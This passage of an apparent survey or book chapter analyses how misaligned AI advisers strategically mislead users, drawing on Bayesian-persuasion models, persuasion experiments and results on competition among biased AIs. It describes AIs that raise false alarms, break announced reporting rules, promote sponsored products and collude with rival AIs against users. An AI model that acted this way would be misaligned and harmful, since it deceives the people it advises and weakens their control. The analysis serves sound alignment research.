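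She may also have to infer the rule from repeated interactions, as the receiver does in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025). The paper puts an upper limit on how much the sender loses by facing such a receiver instead of one who knows the rule from the start. The limit grows with the number of messages and shrinks as the receiver's best actions become more distinct. A persuasive AI therefore has a reason to use few messages and to make them easy to tell apart.

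### Advice about many things at once

An AI that advises on a single machine can distort only one fact. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a user can gain when a misaligned AI reports on many facts together.

The state is a string of n bits. Let each bit stand for a machine, 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The user guesses each bit, repairing the machine for a guess of 1 and leaving it alone for a guess of 0, and gets one point for each correct guess. The AI gets one point for each guess of 1, correct or not. The AI commits in advance to a rule for what it will report about the string, which it sees in full. The user knows the rule and the prior.

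Let R and S be the expected payoffs of the user and the AI. Machine i is faulty with probability pᵢ, and P, the sum of these probabilities, is the expected number of faulty machines. A user acting alone guesses the more likely state of each machine, and R₀ is her expected number of correct guesses. An aligned AI would tell her the whole string, so the aligned-AI benchmark is n.

Yachbes and Tardos start with an accounting inequality. There are four possible outcomes for each machine:

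| Machine | User's decision | Her payoff | AI's payoff | Sum | 1 + bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Repair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sound | Repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Leave | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of their payoffs is never more than 1 plus the bit. Adding over all the machines and taking expectations gives

R + S ≤ n + P.

The two sides are equal unless she sometimes neglects a faulty machine, which lowers both their payoffs. A high payoff for the AI therefore limits hers.

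The next step is to show that the AI can always get a fairly high payoff. Its best rule may be hard to find, but any rule that works sets a minimum for the best one. Yachbes and Tardos use a pairing scheme. The AI looks at the true string, draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both without saying which is real. If they differ, each is real with probability 1/2. She repairs every machine that is faulty in at least one of the strings, because the probability of a fault is then either 1/2 or 1. Machine i is sound in both with probability (1 − pᵢ)², so she repairs it with probability

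1 − (1 − pᵢ)² = pᵢ + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Let eᵢ be the smaller of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ, which is her chance of a mistake about machine i when she acts alone. These chances add up to n − R₀. Since eᵢ is at most 1/2, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) is at least eᵢ/2. Adding over the machines shows that the AI's best payoff is at least

P + (n − R₀)/2.

Putting this into the accounting inequality gives the ceiling on the user's payoff:

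R ≤ n + P − P − (n − R₀)/2 = (n + R₀)/2.

The ceiling is halfway between her acting-alone benchmark, R₀, and her aligned-AI benchmark, so an AI of this kind can give her at most half of what an aligned one would add. Even without advice she can expect to guess at least half the bits correctly, so R₀ is at least n/2 and the ceiling is at most 1.5 times R₀.

The user may get much less than the ceiling. With one machine that is faulty with probability 0.3, the ceiling is 0.85, but she gets 0.7 because the AI does better with a different scheme. The pairing scheme would give the AI only 0.51, and it can get 0.6 by raising a false alarm with probability 3/7 when the machine is sound.

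### Why links between the facts matter

If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing however many there are. The AI can treat each machine separately. It recommends repair for every machine that is at least as likely as not to be faulty. For the others, it recommends repair whenever they are faulty and raises just enough false alarms to bring the posterior down to 1/2. The user then repairs machine i with probability pᵢ + eᵢ. No rule can achieve more, because she would not make the repairs unless at least half of those on each machine were justified. The AI's payoff is P + n − R₀, so by the accounting inequality, hers is at most R₀.

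When the bits are correlated, a report about one machine also changes what she believes about the others. The AI may be unable to raise one belief to 1/2 without pushing another below 1/2. It then has to give up some repairs, and each repair it gives up raises the limit on her payoff by one.

Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six bits, in which only six strings are possible:

| String | Probability |
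|---|---|
| 010111 | 0.3 |
| 001000 | 0.2 |
| 111000 | 0.2 |
| 100110 | 0.1 |
| 100011 | 0.1 |
| 100101 | 0.1 |

The third machine is faulty with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.5. Acting alone, the user expects 5 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 correct guesses. If the machines were independent, the AI could get her to make 5.8 repairs on average. Because they are linked, it can get no more than 5, so the most correct guesses she can expect rises to 6 + 2.9 − 5 = 3.9. One rule that reaches both limits has each report name two strings, which are then equally likely.

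| Strings named in the report | Probability of the report | Machines she repairs | Expected correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100101, 100110 | 0.2 | 1, 4, 5 and 6 | 5 |
| 001000, 010111 | 0.4 | all except 1 | 3.5 |
| 100011, 111000 | 0.2 | all except 4 | 4 |
| 010111, 111000 | 0.2 | all six | 3.5 |

After the first report, for example, she knows that machines 1 and 4 are faulty and that 2 and 3 are sound. Her payoff is 39/31 times what she gets alone, or about 26% more. The largest possible ratio is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2, but Yachbes and Tardos do not determine its exact value.

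They also show that weak correlation can help her only a little. Suppose every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the machines were independent with the same individual probabilities. Her payoff can then exceed R₀ by at most a fraction 2η, which is 10% if η is 0.05.

All these results are upper bounds on the user's payoff, because when several rules are equally good for the AI, Yachbes and Tardos count the one best for her. In the six-bit example, this choice accounts for her entire gain. If the AI says nothing, five machines are as likely to be faulty as not. The model settles ties in the AI's favour, so she repairs those five and leaves the third machine unrepaired. The AI gets 5, just as it does with the informative rule, but she gets only 3.1. Nothing in the AI's objective makes it choose the rule that gives her 3.9, so she can count only on the 3.1 she would get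 by acting alone.

### How people respond to persuasive AI

Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion may not be fully rational. A high rate of compliance doesn't show such harm, since the rational user in the repair example chooses a repair on the AI's advice 60% of the time and ends up no worse off. An experiment on users' welfare therefore has to measure their outcomes as well as their choices.

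*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, a quiz with cash rewards for correct answers. The experiment assigned 354 quiz takers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 to human persuaders who had their own cash incentives, and 180 to work alone. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader argued for the correct one about half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. The quiz takers knew only that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful".

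Quiz takers followed Claude on 88.6% of questions when it argued for the correct answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, people would answer about 71% correctly with Claude and 75% with the humans, so the more persuasive adviser left them slightly worse off. People did better with Claude than alone when it argued for the correct answer, and worse when it argued for the wrong one. They also followed Claude less as the quiz went on, which suggests they were starting to learn its reporting rule.

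A much larger project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured only how far people's opinions moved. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

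| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, which cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

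This is hard to reconcile with a rational user who knows the rule. She would expect a system instructed to argue for one side to find plenty of supporting claims, and would discount them accordingly. But these participants could not know the instructions, and they were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

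In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

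These figures don't measure whether participants ended up better or worse off. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants couldn't be paid for getting them right, and donating left participants worse off only if they would rather have kept the money.

Shopping choices give a partial measure of welfare. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

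The warning told shoppers roughly what rule the chatbot followed, but they still accepted its suggestions. Those with no strong preference may have lost little by doing so, because sponsorship was random and sponsored books were no worse on average than others. When Salvi and colleagues offered shoppers a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the shoppers whom the chatbot had tried to persuade switched from the book to the dollar. A real sponsor might pay to promote a worse or more expensive product, which this design rules out.

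The wording of a message may matter as well as the rule for when to send it. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theory to phrases that change the receiver's belief before she considers the report. Suppose such a phrase made the repair user start from a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.3. The AI could then report two thirds of sound machines as faulty, and she would still repair every machine it reported as faulty. Her true expected payoff would be about 0.53, below the 0.7 she gets without the AI.

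### Models that persuade other models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, replaced the human receiver with a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They had various models try to persuade it of claims from debate websites and similar sources, and measured its agreement on a seven-step scale. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted its position further. A small model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each successful shift, became nearly as persuasive as the large models, and what it learned also worked on other receivers. In a check of 149 transcripts, 45 people judged the receiver's changes of mind to be broadly reasonable.

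However, the persuader's score depended only on the receiver's final position, so the results measure the persuader's payoff but not the receiver's. The receiver also stayed fixed during training, whereas a strategic user would have grown more sceptical as the persuader improved.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tested persuaders that describe their own reporting rule during the conversation. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume he would lie about a bad car 80% of the time. The buyer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the car is to be good when the seller praises it. In one set of tests, GPT-5 persuaded other models 98% of the time when it used this method and showed the calculation, compared with 63% when it made a simple appeal.

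But nothing forces the seller to keep to his 80%, and He et al. count acceptances without checking whether the buyer was right to accept. In the repair example, suppose the AI announces that it will raise false alarms on 3/7 of sound machines, but then calls every machine faulty. A user who believes the announcement will repair every machine and get 0.3.

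## Several AIs, each misaligned in a different way

When the repair AI was the user's only adviser and could commit to a reporting rule, it kept the whole benefit of its advice. A second AI with a different bias can change that. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth, Emily Ryu and Mirah Shi study this kind of rivalry in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which they released in 2025 and revised in February 2026. Their game has three stages:

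1. Each AI's provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how the AI will reply to any message, given what it knows and what it and the user have said so far.
2. The user sees all the rules and decides how she will question the AIs.
3. The AIs observe the facts, she talks to each of them separately, and she acts.

Each AI's payoff depends on the state of the world and on the action the user finally takes, even if another AI persuaded her to take it.

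### Two rival drug makers

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. There are two drugs, A and B, and each patient needs one of them. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Since 60% of patients need A, without advice she always prescribes A and gets 0.6 on average. Each drug's maker sponsors an AI that knows which drug every patient needs. Each AI gets the doctor's payoff plus a bonus of 2 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug.

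| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | AI A's payoff | AI B's payoff | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both AIs are badly misaligned, because each would rather its sponsor's drug went to the wrong patient than the rival drug went to the right one. With either AI as her only adviser, the doctor would be right 60% of the time. AI A would say nothing, because she already prescribes A. AI B would recommend B for everyone who needs it and for two thirds of those who need A. Patients with this recommendation are equally likely to need either drug, so the doctor would follow it if ties are settled in the AI's favour. She would then prescribe B 80% of the time and still be right only 60% of the time.

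If both AIs advise her and follow these rules, AI A gets 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1. It would get 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 by telling her the truth about every patient, so it switches. If both say nothing, AI B gets 0.6, but it would get 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 by telling her the truth.

The same reasoning rules out every other way of misleading her. Let D be the doctor's expected payoff and x the share of patients who get drug A. In equilibrium, neither AI can gain by switching to the truth, so D + 2x must be at least 2.2 for AI A, and D + 2(1 − x) must be at least 1.8 for AI B. Adding the two conditions gives 2D + 2 ≥ 4, so D must be 1. The doctor therefore does as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned AI. Both AIs telling her the truth is one such equilibrium, because neither can hide what the other reveals.

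### Biases that cancel

The last column of the table is always the doctor's payoff plus 1. The bonuses cancel because she prescribes exactly one of the two drugs. Market alignment is the general form of this property. Let u be the user's payoff and vᵢ the payoff of AI i. The market is aligned with error ε if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

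|w₁v₁(a, s) + … + w_k v_k(a, s) + c − u(a, s)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state s. In the example, both weights are 1/2, c is −1 and ε is 0.

The biases can differ in strength. If AI A's bonus were 4 and AI B's were 1, weights of 1/5 and 4/5 would make the weighted average of their payoffs equal to the doctor's payoff plus 0.8. The user doesn't need to know the weights or average anyone's advice, because it is enough that suitable weights exist.

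Market alignment could also come from honest mistakes. Suppose every developer tries to copy the user's payoff function and misses at random, with errors that are independent and average out to zero. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* shows that if there are n combinations of action and state, the market is aligned with error ε, except with probability δ, once the number of AIs exceeds

ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²).

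With two actions, two states, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 254 AIs. Fewer may be enough, because the formula covers the worst case and weights every AI equally. But few users have 254 providers to choose from, and developers often share training data and methods, so their AIs' errors are unlikely to be independent.

### The proof

The main theorem extends the argument about the two drug makers to any number of AIs. Let V* be the aligned-AI benchmark, and let the ideal rule be the conversation rule that an aligned AI would use. By the theorem, the user's expected payoff in any equilibrium is at least V* − 2ε.

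Take any equilibrium and suppose that one AI switches to the ideal rule. The user could ignore all the others and get V* from that AI alone, so after the switch she gets at least V*. In equilibrium, no AI gains by switching, so for every i

E_switch[vᵢ] ≤ E_eq[vᵢ],

where E_switch is the expected value after the switch and E_eq the expected value in equilibrium. Multiplying each of these inequalities by its weight and adding them up gives

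E_switch[Σwᵢvᵢ] ≤ E_eq[Σwᵢvᵢ].

By market alignment, the weighted sum is within ε of u − c. The left side is therefore at least V* − c − ε, and the right side is at most E_eq[u] − c + ε. The constant c cancels, which leaves

E_eq[u] ≥ V* − 2ε.

If an equilibrium were much worse for the user than the truth, it would also be worse for some AI, and that AI would switch to telling the truth.

The guarantee can be loose. Suppose there is a third drug, C, whose maker sponsors no AI, and the two AIs have bonuses of only 0.2. Their average payoff exceeds the doctor's by 0.1 when she prescribes A or B and equals it when she prescribes C. Setting c to −0.05 gives an ε of 0.05, so the theorem guarantees her at least 0.9. She would actually get 1, because the bonuses are too small to make either AI want her to prescribe the wrong drug.

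If ε is 1/2 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing to a user whose payoff runs from 0 to 1. She still can't do worse than she would alone, because she can ignore all the AIs. If ε is 0, the theorem guarantees her the aligned-AI benchmark. She can't beat that benchmark if an aligned AI could tell her everything relevant, so in that case competition satisfies the weak claim but not the strong one.

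### Why it must not matter which AI informs her

The proof adds up one inequality for each AI, describing what happens after that AI switches. The sum makes sense only if the user behaves the same way after a switch, whichever AI made it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* calls this the identical induced distribution condition.

The condition holds whenever the user can learn from the ideal rule which action is best given everything she and the AIs know. She then takes that action no matter who told her. An AI that can pass on all its information can always do this.

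The argument can fail if messages are too short. Suppose there are four drugs and each AI can give only one yes-or-no answer. Even the most useful answer would leave the doctor in some doubt, so if either AI switched to the ideal rule, she would combine its answer with the other AI's old message. The two switches could lead to different prescriptions, and the inequalities would then no longer add up to a statement about a single outcome.

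### A user who commits to simple rules

Even an aligned AI might only bring the user's estimates close to the truth. A tiny difference between two estimates could then change which drug she chooses, so it could matter a great deal which AI had informed her. The second theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* avoids this problem by assuming that the user commits to two simple rules.

The first is to report honestly, in each round of conversation, the payoff she currently expects from each action. The second is to choose randomly, taking each action with a probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is its expected payoff and λ measures how strongly she favours better actions. Economists call this quantal response. With λ at 10, she chooses an action worth 0.51 over one worth 0.49 only 55% of the time, but she chooses 0.9 over 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. Small differences in her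 estimates therefore change the probability of each choice only slightly.

The theorem compares her with a user who knows everything that she and the AIs know between them. Her expected loss is at most the sum of three errors:

| Error | Where it comes from | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 2ε | The AIs' biases don't fully cancel | Add AIs with different biases |
| Choice, ln(m)/λ for m actions | She sometimes picks a worse action | Raise λ |
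| Estimation | Her estimates are still imprecise when the conversation ends, so it still matters slightly who informed her | Talk for longer, or lower λ |

The estimation error shrinks to zero only if the user's information and the AIs' information are substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two noisy readings of the same temperature are substitutes, but two halves of a password are not.

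Raising λ reduces the choice error but magnifies the estimation error. With two actions and λ at 10, the choice error is about 0.07. To keep the main part of the estimation error below 0.1, while allowing a 1% chance that the user and the AI fail to reach agreement, the formula requires more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation. The theorem shows that the loss can vanish in principle, but it guarantees little for conversations of realistic length.

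Randomness also helps the user in the model from *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026). Each adviser has imperfect information about the state, and the user commits to a rule for acting on their reports. A suitable randomised rule makes truthful reporting an equilibrium whatever her prior and gives her the highest possible payoff.

### A user who tests the AIs and picks one

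In the third version of the game, the user tests every AI and works out how well she could expect to do with each one alone. She then uses only the best one, as an employer might sign a contract with one provider after a trial period. The other AIs still gain or lose from what she does.

The 2ε bound now needs no assumption about the information or the length of messages. Suppose the user got less than V* − 2ε in equilibrium. Any AI that switched to the ideal rule would then be her best option, and she would use only that AI. The outcome would therefore be the same whichever AI had switched, and the rest of the first proof applies.

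The user loses little by choosing a single AI because all the AIs in the model have the same information. If each had different information, she might do worse by listening to only one.

### Testing whether biases cancel

The theorems assume that some weighted combination of the AIs' payoffs is close to the user's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* tests this assumption in three experiments that compare language models' judgements with those of a user. None of the experiments involves an AI that tries to influence anyone, so they test whether such a combination exists but not how the AIs would behave strategically.

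The first experiment used 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of short moral situations. GPT-4.1-mini generated the user's payoffs by scoring each action from 0 to 100 as "an everyday person with common sense". A second model, GPT-4.1, rewrote these instructions in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each version. Each new set of scores represented one imperfectly aligned AI. The second experiment used the same method for film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, except that the user's payoffs were average ratings by real people.

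In both, the researchers fitted the best weights on some of the items and measured the squared error on the rest.

| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in squared error, weights not negative | 52% | 75% |
| Cut in squared error, weights also add up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
| Average number of AIs with any weight (first method) | 18 | 26 |

The cuts are in squared error relative to the best single AI, so a cut of 75% means the typical error fell by half, and a cut of 52% means it fell by about 31%. Simply averaging all 100 AIs did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single AI. The results were similar when the AIs had more distinct instructions, such as to judge as a utilitarian or a legal analyst, or to rate films as an action fan.

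The MovieLens result is better evidence than the ETHICS result. In the ETHICS experiment, the same model played both the user and the AIs, so they shared any biases it has. The experiment therefore could not reveal a bias that all language models have but people don't.

The third experiment used OpinionQA, a dataset of real answers to Pew Research opinion surveys from individual Americans and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each of four surveys, the best weighted combination of models matched a person's answers more closely than the best single model did. The match generally improved with more models.

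All three experiments measure average error, but the ε in the theorems is the largest error over all actions and states. A combination can fit well on average and still be far off in the case where an AI has the most to gain from misleading the user.

### Simulating the competition

A fourth experiment tested the strategic part by simulating the game in which the user picks a single AI. It used up to six AIs and small tables of payoffs, most invented and one based on MovieLens. Each AI announced which action it would recommend in each state, and the user picked the AI whose recommendations were best for her. The others then took turns responding, and each made a new offer only if it served the user better than the current one and raised the AI's own payoff.

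In one of the invented tables, the user gets 0.92 if she takes action A in state 1, B in state 2 or C in state 3, and 0.78 from a safe action in any state. AI 1 gets 0.95 when she takes A in state 1 and 0.70 whenever she plays safe, but only 0.10 when she takes B in state 2 or C in state 3. AI 2 stands to gain in the same way from B in state 2, and AI 3 from C in state 3. If the states are equally likely, the bidding can go as follows:

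| Current best offer | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI 1 | A | safe | safe | 0.83 |
| From AI 2 | A | B | safe | 0.87 |
| From AI 3 | A | B | C | 0.92 |

AI 2 can't win the user over by offering only its favourite, because that would be no better for her than AI 1's offer. It also has to recommend A in state 1, although this lowers its payoff there to 0.10. AI 3 then has to match both.

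In every table, the user's payoff in her worst equilibrium was at least V* − 2ε. In some cases it equaled this bound, so no general theorem could guarantee more, but it was usually well above it. Her worst-equilibrium payoff also tended to rise as AIs joined the market, and in most cases adding a second AI made a considerable difference.

In this simulation, an algorithm stands in for the players and finds profitable offers in a table with at most a few dozen entries. The experiment checks the theorem and shows how loose its bound is, but it doesn't show whether real providers or language models would compete this way.

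### Opposed advisers who ignore each other

Several opposed advisers are not enough if each behaves as though it were the only one. The paper demonstrates this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's:

| Defendant | Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
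| Guilty | Convict | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guilty | Acquit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent | Convict | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent | Acquit | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A prosecutor who thinks he is the only adviser says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who thinks the same reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge then acquits everyone he reports as innocent (the example breaks ties in favour of acquittal), and her expected payoff is 5/3. She would get the same payoff by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer, and she would get 2 if she knew the truth.

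A prosecutor who knew about his rival would not stay silent. Under the defence lawyer's rule, the judge convicts only half of the guilty, which gives the prosecutor a payoff of 2/3. If he revealed who was guilty, she would convict them all and he would get 4/3. The user's gain therefore depends on each provider knowing about the others and adjusting its AI in response. Asking several chatbots the same question is not enough if each developer designed its chatbot as though it were the only one.

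### Where the guarantee breaks down

The most obvious problem is a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose a user can choose between two repair AIs that both get 1 from every repair, whether or not the machine is faulty. If both raise false alarms on 3/7 of sound machines, neither has a reason to change, and she gets 0.7, the same as she would get without them. Adding a hundred more AIs like them would change nothing. No weights could bring ε below 1/2, because the AIs' payoffs don't depend on the condition of the machine. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* leaves open how to audit a market for such gaps and how to train models that would fill them.

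Collusion is a second problem, since an equilibrium only rules out gains from one AI changing its strategy alone. Market alignment offers some protection. If ε is 0, any agreement that makes the user worse off than truth-telling would must also hurt at least one AI with positive weight, so that AI would refuse.

But it might accept if the others paid it. In the version of the drug example with bonuses of 4 and 1, AI A gets 3.4 and AI B gets 1.4 when both tell the truth. If both said nothing, the doctor would always prescribe A, and the AIs would get 4.6 and 0.6. AI A's sponsor could then pay AI B's sponsor 1 for its silence, and both would be better off than with the truth. The doctor's payoff would fall back to 0.6, even though the market is perfectly aligned in this example.

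AIs may also learn to cooperate without an agreement. The evidence comes from simulated markets in which language models set prices, a different task from giving advice. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that the tendency varies widely between models. On its main index of collusion, markets of Claude agents averaged 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. Despite their low score, the GPT agents followed one another to an average price above what a monopolist would charge. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that an instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost in most of the markets it tested.

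The theorems also assume that the user knows every AI's conversation rule. If she couldn't tell that an AI had become honest, she wouldn't act any differently, and the AI would gain nothing by switching. Collina and her co-authors argue that she knows the rule indirectly, from which product she is using and how it has answered her and others. This seems reasonable when she soon finds out the right answer, but a doctor who never learns whether the other drug would have worked better has much less to go on. They also acknowledge that commitment may become a poor assumption as AI systems change more over time, and that cheap talk may then be the better model.

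Finally, the players may be unable to work out their best strategies. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) study several advisers who each send one message. They prove that finding an adviser's best response is NP-hard even with two advisers, so no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* acknowledges that its equilibrium assumption is demanding and calls for methods that don't rely on it.

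The difficulty of finding a best response may matter less here than it seems, because the main proof only uses switches to the ideal rule. An AI only has to recognize when that rule would serve it better than what it is doing now, which is much easier if the ideal rule is to reveal everything.

Hossain and colleagues also show that full honesty is often an equilibrium but not always the only one. They used a neural network to find approximate equilibria that the advisers preferred to full honesty. Market alignment is useful because it limits how bad any such equilibrium can be for the user.

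### Earlier models of rival persuaders

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, had already shown that competition among advisers can increase or reduce what they reveal. They also identify the condition on the information each adviser can provide under which competing advisers always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. It holds, for example, if each adviser can always add to what the others have revealed. This guarantee is weaker than the 2ε bound, because advisers who share a bias would reveal little if they colluded. Yachbes and Tardos, who studied a single misaligned adviser, describe broad claims about equilibria with several advisers as delicate.

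Other models get closer to full honesty. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each adviser wants the user to choose its own proposal. Advisers reveal more as their number grows, and in the limit they reveal everything. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study a user who chooses one adviser and deals only with that one. If the advisers are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, she gets the whole benefit of their information in every equilibrium. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, this result requires each adviser to have some chance of being perfectly aligned with her, which market alignment does not require.

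There is some evidence from people as well. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, two persuaders who took turns in public revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, and it is the best-known proposal for using misaligned AIs against each other. Two AIs argue about a claim in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. Each AI cares only about winning, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The hope is that honesty will be the best strategy because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

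Debaters don't satisfy market alignment. Suppose one AI gets 1 if the user repairs a machine and the other gets 1 if she leaves it alone. Any weighted average of their payoffs depends only on her decision, so it can't match her payoff, which also depends on whether the machine is faulty.

She can still learn the truth if both AIs commit to their rules and she hears both. Either AI can ensure that she repairs exactly the 30% of machines that are faulty by telling the whole truth. If the AI that opposes repairs left her in any doubt, its rival could report every faulty machine and add a few false alarms, few enough that she would still believe a report in the doubtful cases. She would then repair more than 30% of the machines, so the AI that opposes repairs does best to leave no doubt. Hossain and colleagues describe a general result of this kind by Ravindran and Cui, in which advisers with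 exactly opposed interests reveal everything if they have enough different messages to choose from. So although market alignment is sufficient for the user to do well, it isn't necessary.

Without commitment or evidence, though, a debate about the machine would be useless, because one AI would always call it faulty and the other would always call it sound. Debate depends on the judge being able to check something, such as a photograph of a cracked part or a single step in a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later studied on which problems an honest debater with limited computing power can win when the judge can consult human judgement only a limited number of times.

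Debate and market competition also give the AIs different goals. A debater tries to get the judge to choose it, while a drug maker's AI tries to get the doctor to prescribe a particular drug, no matter who convinces her. Market competition can therefore cover decisions with many options and AIs whose goals partly overlap.

### Many users with different goals

The theorems so far assume a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends them to users with different goals. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on whether an AI can treat each user differently.

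Suppose one of 20 shares will rise, and each is equally likely to do so. Two investors each get 1 for buying the right share, 0 for buying a wrong one and 0.1 for keeping their cash. Without advice, both keep their cash, because a guess earns 0.05 on average. Two AIs know which share will rise. The first AI gets 1 if investor 1 buys that share and 2 if investor 2 keeps her cash. The second AI's payoffs are the same with the investors swapped.

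If each AI must answer everyone in the same way, both AIs can stay silent in equilibrium. Each AI then gets a payoff of 2, whereas an AI that named the share would inform both investors and get only 1. The investors get 0.1 each, although either AI could have given them 1.

If the AIs can tell their users apart, silence is no longer an equilibrium. The first AI can name the share to investor 1 alone and get 3, and the second can do the same for investor 2. Each investor and each AI then gets 1, which is less than the 2 each AI got when both AIs were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to price competition, where firms that can charge each customer a different price may undercut one another until all the firms are worse off.

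Their theorem for personalised AIs requires each AI's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user. For each user, some weighted combination of the different AIs' parts for her must be close to her own payoff. Only some of the providers need to meet this condition. The AIs may also know different things, but the benchmark is then lower because it counts only the information that all the providers in that group share.

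When every user gets the same AI, as with an open-weight model or anonymous access, the guarantee needs a stronger condition: each AI must itself care about some weighted combination of the users' payoffs. Even then, adding a user can break the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only user the truth, and she gets a payoff of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, it stops telling either of them anything, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised AIs, she would have kept her guarantee.

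Personalisation looks good for users here only because the AIs compete. A single persuader that can tailor its messages can exploit each user separately. In the theorem, competition protects users because a rival can always offer any of them something better.

Collina and colleagues also tested their conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The weaker condition fitted better as they added models, but some groups remained harder to match. When they grouped people by political ideology, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to match.

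The stronger condition was harder to meet. The guarantee for a shared AI allows a loss of 2ε times a factor that grows when no provider cares much about some group. With a single model, this factor ranged from about 7 for the best model to more than 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two models reduced it by orders of magnitude, because different models fitted different groups. As in the earlier experiments, nobody was competing for these users, and the errors were averages, not the worst-case errors the theorems require.

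## An AI that shortlists options for a user who makes mistakes

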